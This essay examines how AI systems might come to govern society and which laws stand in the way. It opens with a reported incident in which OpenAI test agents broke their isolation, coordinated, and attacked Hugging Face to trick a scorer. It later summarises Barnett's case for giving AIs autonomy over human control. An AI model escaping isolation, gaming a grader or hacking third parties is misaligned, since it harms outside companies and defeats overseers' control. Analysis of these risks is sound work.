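In July 2026, AI agents coordinated without permission on a far larger scale. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find ways into vulnerable software and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 went on to attack a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by outside investigators given access by OpenAI.

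The hundreds of agents that attacked the company apparently only wanted to get a passing score on a test. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for another way to pass. In their written reasoning, they most often said they joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, according to Greenblatt (2026). They had already worked out answers that would have passed, but they attacked instead of using them because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them.

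Their organisation looked much more like government than anything on Moltbook. One agent acted as coordinator and, while it was active, sent out about a tenth of all assignments. Nine of 30 sampled agents had at some point worked on a job traceable to it. The agents developed signals for claiming a task, pausing work and vetoing a plan. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

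None of this amounts to an aim to rule. The agents shared a goal because the test had given them the same one, and Wijk and colleagues describe no plan to govern people or to hold power after the test. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. But they did break into another company's computers, just to get a score they couldn't get honestly. This supports one premise of Dung's argument about AI systems seizing control, that the same means can be useful for very different goals.

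Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task and joined anyway, though at least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. The ease with which they cooperated is a problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposed bargain with AI systems. Salib and Goldstein accepted that many copies acting together could destroy the incentive to keep the peace, and most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model.

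This evidence is limited, partly because a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important beyond what they noted. They covered only part of the episode, because agents had used similar message boards in training since May. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. People trying to supervise a government of AI agents would also have to deal every day with more material than they could analyse without unreliable agents.

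One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last, because a later group of agents might hide its activity better. METR had made a related point about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating it found somewhat reassuring because the cheating was so easy to see.

Running all 700 agents gave OpenAI a great advantage, because no single company could have switched them all off if they had belonged to different owners. According to Reid and colleagues, an organisation has the most control when it runs every agent involved, because it can change or stop any of them. It has less control once other organisations' agents take part, and no central authority governs agents on the open internet.

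## What would a society run by machines look like?

A society run by AI agents with thousands of different owners would be very different from one run by a single system that nobody controlled. Novelists, economists and philosophers have described both, along with several arrangements in between. The table groups them into five forms, although a real society might mix them or gradually change from one to another.

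| Form | Who makes the rules | Who owns the wealth | Who enforces the rules | Can people object, leave or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who follow machine advice | Legislators in law, the advising system in fact | Much the same people as today | Officials and police, acting on the system's recommendations | They can appeal, emigrate and vote, but may no longer know how to manage without the system |
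| Machine guardian | The guardian, openly or in secret | People, though the guardian steers the economy | The guardian | They can complain, but the guardian can work around them |
| Machine economy | A human parliament, or the machines that do the work | AI-run firms, with people holding shares or receiving payments | The state, probably with AI police | Owners can protect themselves better than people who live on payments |
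| Mixed society | Human and AI citizens together | Both | Shared courts and police | They can vote, sue and campaign, but AI voters could block a reversal |
| Singleton | One unchallenged system | Whoever the system allows | The system | Only as far as the system permits |

### Officials who follow machine advice

The mildest form would look much like the present. Ministers, judges and tax inspectors would keep their jobs, but they would nearly always approve what the software recommended. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), calls this an algocracy, a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit what the people involved can do. He assumes that officials will come to rely on software because it seems faster and more accurate than they are, not that machines will seize power.

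One of his examples is an Amazon warehouse. People traditionally stocked warehouses in ways anyone could follow, with books in one place and furniture in another. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room, so a novel may end up beside a kettle. This is apparently more efficient, but a worker can find the kettle only by following the route the software plots. A tax inspector whose software weighed thousands of interacting factors would be in a similar position. She could refuse to investigate someone it had flagged, but she would have no grounds to do so.

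Governments might also lose a safeguard. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) points out that the United States Constitution relies on friction between officials with different judgements and incentives to keep power in check. If every department took its advice from the same system, there would be less disagreement to slow a bad decision.

Citizens could still elect a government that cancelled the software contract, so this form is the easiest of the five to reverse, at least until officials forget how to work without the advice.

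### A machine guardian

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) shows how advice could turn into government. In 2052, four computers known as the Machines plan the world's economy, and war and unemployment have disappeared. Officially, the Machines only give advice. When a canal falls behind schedule and a food plant in China lays off workers, the head of the world government suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines, is deliberately ignoring their advice. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines had allowed for the disobedience and caused the small failures themselves so that their opponents would lose influential jobs.

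Asimov assumes that the Machines cannot act against humanity. His fictional robots obey a law against harming any human being, and the Machines have widened it to cover humanity as a whole. The Machines protect themselves only because people would be worse off without them. Calvin finds this wonderful and the head of government finds it horrible, but neither knows what future the Machines are working towards. People still own property, hold office and object freely, but the Machines include those objections in their plans.

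In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes several possible AI guardians. He assumes that they are superintelligent and that the two most relevant here want people to flourish. His "benevolent dictator" rules openly. It divides the world into sectors with different ways of life and lets people move between them, but nobody can leave its rule, and it watches everyone closely enough to prevent crime and stop anyone building a rival. His "protector god" helps people so subtly that many of them doubt it exists. This preserves their feeling of being in control but makes it hard for them to appeal against its decisions.

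### A machine economy

A society could keep its human parliament while AI systems did nearly all the work. People would then live on what they owned or, less securely, on what the state paid them.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an unusual machine society, made up of "ems". An em is an emulation of a particular person's brain, which engineers would make by scanning the brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. Hanson assumes that this becomes possible before anyone builds other software as capable as a human, and that ems compete in fairly free markets. He then uses ordinary economics to predict what follows. Because ems are easy to copy, their wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Most ems are copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people. They live in a few dense cities and typically think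 about a thousand times faster than humans, and their economy doubles every month or so.

Humans can't compete for jobs in this economy, so they retire. Those who own shares or land quickly grow rich, while those with nothing depend on charity, or on insurance if they bought some in time. Suppose humans start with half the economy and, because they spend some of their income, their holdings grow by 90 per cent a month while the whole economy doubles. After two years their holdings are nearly five million times larger, but their share of the economy has fallen from 50 per cent to about 15. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment.

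Ems would probably make most of the rules, since human politics would be far too slow for them. A parliamentary debate that took humans a week would last 19 years for an em running a thousand times faster. Hanson expects ems to leave human property alone, much as workers today don't rob pensioners, because weakening property law would put their own property at risk. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because workers expect to become pensioners themselves, whereas ems could protect retired ems without protecting retired humans.

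### A society with AI citizens

In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a humanoid robot called Sophia, and Tokyo gave online "residency" to a chatbot that played a seven-year-old boy. Chesterman regards these as publicity stunts. In a genuine mixed society, AI systems would own property, vote and perhaps sit in parliament, and the same courts would hear cases from humans and machines.

People would have more ways to object under a shared constitution than in the other forms, and whether this counted as machine rule would depend on how often the AI citizens got their way. If the law let them copy themselves, they might outvote humans within weeks. Chesterman questions more generally whether human law would remain sovereign over entities that plan and act far faster than people can follow. If it didn't, the constitution would last only as long as the AI citizens chose to respect it.

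### A single system with unchallenged control

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. People living under a singleton could still pursue their own goals, as they do in a liberal state. The term describes how secure a ruler is, so a guardian that nobody could challenge would also be a singleton.

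A machine singleton might be almost impossible to notice in daily life if it enforced only a few background conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons. Bostrom sees advantages in such an arrangement, because states often build weapons out of fear of one another, and a singleton could end an arms race that no single state dared to leave. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind, partly because human societies have grown from hunter-gatherer bands into nation states and international alliances.

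The main danger is that everyone would live under the same government. If 20 states of equal size each had an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, two would do so on average. If a single system with the same 10 per cent chance ruled instead, the average share of people living under tyranny would still be a tenth, but there would be a one in ten chance of everyone living under it. Bostrom notes that such a failure would also be harder to correct, because there would be no rival to overtake the bad government, no foreign country to flee to and no better-run neighbour to copy. With good enough surveillance and control over people's minds, a singleton might last for ever.

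### Would machine-made rules still count as law?

Kolt tests lawmaking by AI agents against standards that legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz developed for human governments. Under these standards, laws should be public, general enough to cover whole classes of cases, and stable enough for people to know what they are. People should also be able to understand and obey them.

Machine-made rules could fail each test. Suppose an AI system writes a city's hygiene code and revises it every hour as new data arrive. The code would be too unstable for a baker to keep up with. If the system fines her and gives reasons that no human can follow, she can't learn what to do differently. It might require her to guard against 40,000 separate risks, which another AI system could manage but she could not. It might also set a temperature for her oven alone, adjust it by the minute and never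 publish it. Kolt argues that constantly adapting rules of this last kind would be arbitrary power rather than law, and that the rule of law exists to prevent such power.

AI systems could also do well on these tests. Kolt acknowledges that they might make the law more consistent, and a parliament that still had to pass the laws they drafted could insist on clear, published rules that changed once a year. A guardian or a singleton would have to impose such limits on itself. Asimov's Machines fail the publicity test, however kind they are, because their opponents never learn which rule they broke. In Hanson's economy, rules could change too quickly for humans, since one that fast ems kept for ten of their years would last less than four days for a human.

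It is also unclear what would make a machine ruler follow its own rules. People obey the law partly from fear of punishment and partly because they accept it as binding. Kolt doubts that punishment would work on superintelligent agents, since people might be unable to disable them and the agents might not respond to penalties as people do. An agent that took what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view" would treat the law as a standard for its own conduct even when nobody could enforce it. But nobody yet knows whether developers can build such an agent, or how they would tell it apart from one that had only learned to pass their tests.

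An agent that writes law can also favour itself, for example by loosening the rules on cryptocurrency so that AI agents can trade more freely. A mild precedent already exists for AI systems helping to write their own rules. Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. Kolt points out that the company invited the models into this role and that they didn't scheme their way into it.

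### Perfect enforcement

Governments have never caught every offender, and legislators set penalties with that in mind. Kolt expects AI agents could make "perfect enforcement" possible, for instance by watching street cameras and issuing a fine for every traffic violation. Suppose a driver slightly exceeds the speed limit ten times a week, the fine is $100, and police catch one offence in a thousand. She would pay an average of $52 a year, but $52,000 if cameras caught every offence.

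A legislature could fix that by cutting the fine to ten cents, which would bring her bill back to $52. Catching everyone might also be fairer than leaving officers to decide whom to stop. But changing the fine would not solve the problem of unjust laws. Texas criminalised gay sex until 2003, when the Supreme Court struck down the law after two men challenged their convictions. Police had rarely enforced it, so gay couples could live together, and many of their neighbours gradually came to think the law was wrong. If the state had detected every offence, far fewer couples could have lived openly enough to change anyone's mind.

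Kolt warns that perfect enforcement could end civil disobedience, and that people who want to challenge a law might be punished before a court hears them. Perfect enforcement would also give great power to whoever controls the agents, such as a government that wants to silence its critics. Under a singleton, people would lose their last informal way of objecting, which is to disobey quietly.

### When a few models decide most cases

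When the same few models draft the laws and decide the cases, Kolt calls the result a "legal monoculture". It could produce worse decisions even if each model were better than the average judge. Suppose three appeal judges each get 10 per cent of cases wrong, and their mistakes are independent. At least two of them will be wrong in only 2.8 per cent of cases, so that is how often the majority errs. Now replace them with three copies of a model that is wrong in just 5 per cent of cases. If the copies always agree, the court errs in 5 per cent of cases, nearly twice as often. (Real judges share some blind spots too, so the actual difference would be smaller.)

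If courts all used one model, they would also lose the disagreements between judges that reveal unclear laws. Suppose a tenancy law requires "a month's notice" and the model wrongly treats this as 28 days. Every tribunal that used the model would let landlords evict tenants up to three days early. Human judges would probably disagree about the wording, and a higher court or the legislature would then settle it. With one model, there might be no disagreement to prompt a review. Courts could use different models at each level, but this would help only if the models didn't make the same mistakes.

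### Would it be wrong if the machines governed well?

Even if a system avoided all these problems and governed better than any human government had, Danaher thinks its results would matter but would not be enough to make it legitimate. A government that can coerce people must also let them understand its decisions and take part in them, because otherwise it doesn't respect them as equals. Relying more on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens a government's legitimacy even when it improves the results.

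He models this on the philosopher David Estlund's argument about rule by experts. Estlund argues that knowing better than others which policies will work is not enough to justify governing them, because experts may be unable to explain their decisions in terms everyone else can grasp. Danaher thinks algorithms may be even worse at this than experts.

How much people need to understand is hard to specify. Danaher considers software that selects taxpayers for investigation. He argues that citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, which takes more than knowing that it picks likely evaders but doesn't require following it in fine detail. Designers could try to make this possible, but trade secrecy is an obstacle, machine-learning systems often can't produce explanations of their outputs, and each program depends on many others.

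He still thinks simply dismantling such systems would be a mistake. Catching tax evaders pays for public services, and a carefully designed program might be less biased than an official. He looks at ways to keep people involved, from human review to merging humans with machines, and doubts that any would be enough alone.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that this account is too simple, and that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties, so critics need another explanation of why rule by algorithms would be illegitimate. This argument applies better to a machine that governs without humans than to a ministry that uses software, because a minister still owes citizens an explanation.

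Opacity also makes it harder to tell whether a system governs well. People need a way to check its results without relying on its own reports. In Asimov's story nobody has one, so Calvin's confidence in the Machines rests entirely on her belief that their makers built them correctly.

### The objection to a kind master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects even to a superintelligence that treats people well. He relies on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the US Republican Party. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's version, one agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests, even if it never does interfere. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested in 1970 that people might be lucky enough to become the machines' pets. A dog with a kind owner may roam the house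 freely, but only as long as the owner allows it.

Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool for carrying out human decisions, but he argues that people ruled by a superintelligence would not be free, even if it asked them what they wanted and then did it. In his view, power is compatible with freedom only if people can challenge it and, as a last resort, overthrow whoever holds it. They could not overthrow a superintelligence that could defeat every attempt to limit it. Even if the machine never wanted to harm anyone, it would still have the power to do so. For people to be free, it would have to be incapable of acting against their interests. Sparrow doubts that people could impose such a limit, and he warns that fixing a machine's goals permanently would make any mistakes in them permanent too.

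This standard may seem too strict. The army could overthrow the government in many democracies, yet few people would call the citizens the army's slaves. A republican could answer that soldiers may refuse orders, and that the army depends on taxes and answers to the courts. If that is right, domination is a matter of degree, and people would be less dominated by a machine if they kept some real means of stopping it. Officials who followed a machine's advice could keep such means, but by definition nobody could stop a machine singleton.

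Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad, and compares it to the existence of God. Many believers accept that an all-powerful God could interfere in their lives at any time and don't think themselves worse off for it. But they usually take God's goodness to be certain, whereas a machine's goodness would depend on the engineers who built it.

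### The case for peaceful disempowerment

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2025) rejects the assumption that humans must stay in charge for the future to go well. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humans would lose most of their relative wealth and influence but keep their rights. Many would still become richer in absolute terms, as some landed aristocrats did during the industrial revolution.

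Barnett's moral argument is that a mind's freedom shouldn't depend on whether it is biological. Parents accept that their children will grow up, gain power and use it in ways the parents wouldn't choose, and he sees no good reason to treat an equally sophisticated AI system differently. He asks readers to imagine genetically engineered people who exist only to serve their parents and are brainwashed if they develop their own goals. Most people would be horrified by this, and he thinks much work on AI alignment follows the same logic.

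The comparison works only if AI systems develop the relevant kind of mind. Barnett expects advanced systems to have complex preferences and sees good reasons to believe they could be conscious, but Chesterman finds no evidence of consciousness in today's systems. Barnett also accepts that governments should grant freedoms cautiously, because people know far less about how advanced AI will turn out than about how children do.

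Even if AI systems deserved the same freedom as human adults, that wouldn't entitle them to run society, because an adult's freedom doesn't include authority over other adults. Barnett could reply that nobody would have to grant them authority, since they might gain influence fairly by working and trading under the same rules as everyone else. But the same rules can have very different effects on beings that can copy themselves, so a legislature that applied them unchanged would in practice help decide who ended up in charge.

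Sparrow and Barnett are also partly describing different societies. Barnett doesn't count a transition as peaceful if AI systems subvert the law so completely that humans lose all their rights. Sparrow's objection would be much weaker if something more reliable than goodwill protected those rights, such as the AI systems' own need for a stable legal order. But if the systems could cancel the rights at will, humans might live very comfortably but have no way to stop the arrangement from ending.

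## Which laws already stand in the way?

Several existing laws would block some of the steps towards machine rule, though few lawmakers have had it in mind. Some deny AI systems rights, some hold a human responsible for what a system does, and others reserve certain decisions for people. A bill before the United States Congress would go further and ban building the most powerful systems.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

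A European Parliament resolution of 16 February 2017 included a list of ideas about who should pay when a robot causes damage. One was to give robots a new status as "electronic persons", which Parliament asked the Commission only to study, as something for "the long run". Others, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, were much less dramatic.

Even so, more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter in April 2018 urging the Commission to refuse. They rejected each model such a status could follow. If a robot were a person in the way humans are, it would hold human rights, such as dignity and citizenship. A company needs people to represent and direct it, and a trust needs a trustee. The signatories also thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do.

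The signatories' point about companies describes how companies have usually worked. It doesn't show that the law requires people to direct them, and Bayern's plan for a company with no members puts that in doubt. The signatories still got the result they wanted, because the Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In 2019, experts it had appointed found no need for it, since existing persons could generally answer for the harm. In October 2020, Parliament itself asked that any new liability rules start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality. No such clause became law, so Europe dropped the idea of electronic persons without prohibiting them.

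### American states that deny AI personhood

Four American states have written the refusal into law.

| State | Date | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force 1 July 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | In force 12 April 2023 | Excludes AI from the word "person" in the state's code |
| Utah | In force 1 May 2024 | Forbids courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature to grant or recognise AI personhood |
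| Tennessee | Enacted April 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines from the word "person" |

In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) counts only Idaho's and Utah's laws as true bans, because North Dakota's merely defines a word used in the state's other statutes. Tennessee's law does the same, according to FastDemocracy's summary.

The first of these laws had little to do with AI. Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned her colleagues about a tree that owned itself and a Texas brothel that was supposedly about to give its robots workers' rights. She said the farming industry had raised the issue with her because it worried that animals might gain personhood. Utah's sponsor mainly objected to environmentalists, some of whom wanted legal rights for the Great Salt Lake, and the statute lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. The concerns of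 Tennessee's sponsors were closer to machine rule. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites AI systems that companies have named as chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office.

Oklahoma nearly became the fifth state. Its House passed HB 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), and a committee then recommended it (JD Supra, *Proposed State AI Law Update*, 2026). But Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after 21 April, when the bill was waiting for a floor vote, so it appears to have died when the session ended in May. In Kentucky, Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a bill in September that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky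 law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts related bills in twelve states since 2022, including some that also declare that AI cannot be conscious.

### Would a ban stop an AI manager?

Under Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), "a governmental entity may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence. The code defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or any other person.

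This probably wouldn't stop an AI system from managing a company. Suppose a Utah tent retailer lets an AI agent order its stock, and a supplier sues over an unpaid bill. The retailer made the contract and is the defendant, so a judge can decide the case without recognising any rights or duties of the agent. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* reads the state laws the same way and suggests that someone could set up a corporation with AI agents in charge. If Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, is right about LLCs, an AI system could have most of what these states meant to deny it, as long as a company was the legal holder.

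North Dakota's and Tennessee's definitions of "person" might be slightly more of an obstacle, because an AI system could not hold the title of manager where a company statute requires a "person". But the owners could appoint a human who approved whatever the system recommended. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* also still includes any organisation in its definition of "person", with no exception for one run by software.

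Idaho's ban on AI personhood is less clear. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) protects the status of companies and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022, but a court might refuse that protection to a newer kind of entity, such as Delaware's proposed AIC. Linda Halsey, a legal scholar whom Liebman cites, has urged Idaho to repeal the ban because she thinks it conflicts with the legal status of companies that operate through AI. A pending Ohio bill would explicitly deny AI systems legal rights as managers, spouses and property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws*.

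### How firmly the bans hold

A later legislature can repeal any of these laws by an ordinary vote. The Regulatory Review therefore overstates their strength when it objects that they close the question permanently because none has an expiry date or requires lawmakers to look at new science. The bans restrain judges more than legislatures. In Utah, for example, the imaginary AI system in Solum's article could not win its freedom by impressing a state court with its testimony.

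State laws also cannot override the federal Constitution. Companies won many of their most important rights, including the right to spend money on politics, in federal constitutional cases. If the Supreme Court ever extended such a right to an AI system, the bans in Idaho and Utah could not take it away.

Nobody has yet tested a ban in a case about AI. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, sued Utah in January 2025. Davis explains in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* that the group argued the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away judges' power to decide who has rights. Liebman reports that a trial court dismissed the case that May on justiciability grounds, meaning it was not a dispute the court could properly decide. The Regulatory Review still described the case as pending in June 2026, so there may have been an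 appeal.

### "The AI did it"

Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, was worried about companies as well as machines. According to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he feared that the operator of a self-driving car might blame a crash on the software. Denying the software personhood is an indirect way to prevent this, because a defendant can still blame something that isn't a person, as drivers do when they blame a crash on ice.

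Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, covers lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. According to the National Law Review, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose a landlord lets an AI agent manage a block of flats. The agent turns off the heating in January to save money, a pipe bursts, and a tenant sues. Under the section, the landlord can't defend himself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but he keeps his other defences. He can still argue that he took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the decision, or that the developer was more at fault, so the tenant could still lose.

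The rule is too new for appeal courts to have settled such questions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay.

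Europe is also making it easier to sue the makers of software. A directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

Liability rules give owners a reason to supervise their AI agents, even if no legislature ever considers AI personhood. But a company with almost no capital can't pay damages, no matter which defences the law has removed. The rules also apply only when someone suffers a harm that the law recognises, so an AI agent could direct a large, profitable company for decades without giving anyone grounds to sue.

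### Decisions that need a human

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a state benefit would normally qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

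A bank could try to avoid the EU's limits on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" after the software has decided. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to repay a debt, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. But the German court handling the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to people with poor scores. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

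The same reasoning could apply beyond credit. If a benefits office nearly always followed a fraud score, the score could count as the decision, even if an official signed the letter. The court did not define "strongly". An office that followed the score 99 times in 100 would probably be covered, but the answer is much less clear for one that followed it 70 times. In 2025 the court considered the case of a woman who had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract costing €10 a month. It added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

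Article 22 also has large gaps. It protects individuals, so it doesn't apply when software ranks companies' bids for a road contract, drafts a statute or plans a budget. Its exception for decisions authorised by law also lets parliaments automate a good deal. Germany, for example, allows fully automated administrative decisions where a law permits them and the official would have had no discretion. That condition keeps judgement with people, but it might not prevent a scheme like Robodebt, whose calculations required only division. Robodebt's victims also had a formal right to contest decisions, much like the one Article 22 guarantees.

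Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop it. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, screening job applicants and helping judges apply the law. Two people must generally confirm a match from a system that identifies people at a distance, such as a face-recognition camera, before anyone acts on it.

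No court has tested Article 14, because it doesn't yet apply to these systems. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the automated soldiers that Davidson and colleagues think could make a coup possible.

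Once the oversight rule applies, its effect will depend on working conditions as much as on design. A clerk who signs 400 letters in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Even if her screen has a button for reversing the system's decision, she has too little time to judge when to use it. The Act requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which would help if regulators interpreted that requirement as including enough time.

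Governments outside the EU have also relaxed their rules. Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in 2025. Colorado passed the first general AI law of any American state in 2024. The AI company xAI sued to block it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law about automated decisions, according to the National Law Review. Many of the relaxed rules were burdensome, and some may have been badly drafted. Still, the changes fit a prediction by Kulveit and colleagues that the more a safeguard costs firms, the harder they will try to escape it.

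### Office and the vote

Rules about who may vote or hold office are the strongest barrier. The president of the United States must be a natural-born citizen and at least 35 years old. As Diella's critics pointed out, Albania's constitutional requirements for ministers exclude software. Electoral laws elsewhere set requirements for birth, age and residence that no program could meet. Many of these rules are in constitutions, so a legislature that wanted to let AI systems vote would usually need far more than an ordinary majority.

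Candidates have already tested these laws. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. The state's top election official objected that only a real person could hold the office. Miller appeared on the ballot under his own name and lost. In Britain that year, a businessman campaigned for a seat in Parliament with a chatbot called "AI Steve" and won 179 votes.

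The rules kept both chatbots from standing for office, but they would not have stopped Miller from keeping his promise if he had won. Under Germany's constitution, members of parliament are not bound by instructions, so nobody could force a member to obey a program she had promised to follow, but she could still choose to obey it at every vote. For now, voters protect against this better than the law does, because hardly any of them wanted such a representative.

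The rules on voting also have a small gap. In the few places where companies may vote, such as some small towns in Delaware, an AI system that managed a company might choose how the company's human representative voted.

### Forbidding superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently prohibit anyone in the United States from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. It would also pause some other advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

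Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a two-part definition in the bill. The first part covers superintelligence in the usual sense, meaning a system that could outperform humans at most intellectual tasks. The second covers any system able to plan and act in ways that might wipe out humanity or end human control. The second part matters more for machine rule, because a system might be able to seize control without outperforming people at most tasks.

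Both parts raise the problem of knowing what a system can do before it exists. New models often surprise their developers, and a ban that applied only once someone had demonstrated superintelligence would come too late. The bill partly addresses this by requiring companies to get federal approval before they develop or release certain advanced models. The new department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

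The bill was still in committee in early November and will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but President Trump's administration has prioritized AI development and competition with other countries. The bill calls for international agreements because a ban in one country would not stop developers in another.

Even a worldwide ban on superintelligence would leave open the slower route of gradual disempowerment. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require superintelligence, so every system that firms and ministries came to depend on could be legal under the bill.

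### Control without a title

Most of these rules cover who holds a right or title and who is liable, and do much less to regulate who makes the decisions in practice. For example, a director who accepts every recommendation from her software complies with nearly all of them.

British company law has a rule meant to catch people who run companies from behind the scenes. If a company's directors usually act on someone's instructions, that person counts as a "shadow director" and can owe the company a director's duties, even if its records don't name them. But the Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as a "person", so the rule doesn't cover an AI system that the directors always obey. Refusing AI legal personhood keeps this gap open, although granting personhood would be a strange way to close it, since the directors could then share the blame with a machine.

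The SCHUFA judgment is the closest equivalent to a shadow-director rule for software, because its test is whether people actually depart from the machine's answer. It applies only in the European Union, and only to decisions about individuals. Utah's ban on AI personhood would not stop a town council from letting an AI agent decide every parking permit, as long as a clerk signed the letters.

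## How seriously should lawmakers take a risk this uncertain?

Closing gaps like these would cost money and slow some useful work, so lawmakers need some idea of how likely machine rule is. The closest questions in the main expert surveys are about human extinction, permanent disempowerment or mass death, not machine rule itself.

### What experts expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading journals or conferences. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

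Each researcher saw one of three versions of the survey question, chosen at random. The general version, quoted in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, asks how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second covers only cases where humans cannot control advanced AI, and the third covers only the next 100 years. The median answer to the general version was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions, about half the researchers gave at least 10 per cent and a quarter gave at least 25 per cent.

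The Forecasting Research Institute puts its questions to a standing panel of AI experts and to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these medians for the experts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
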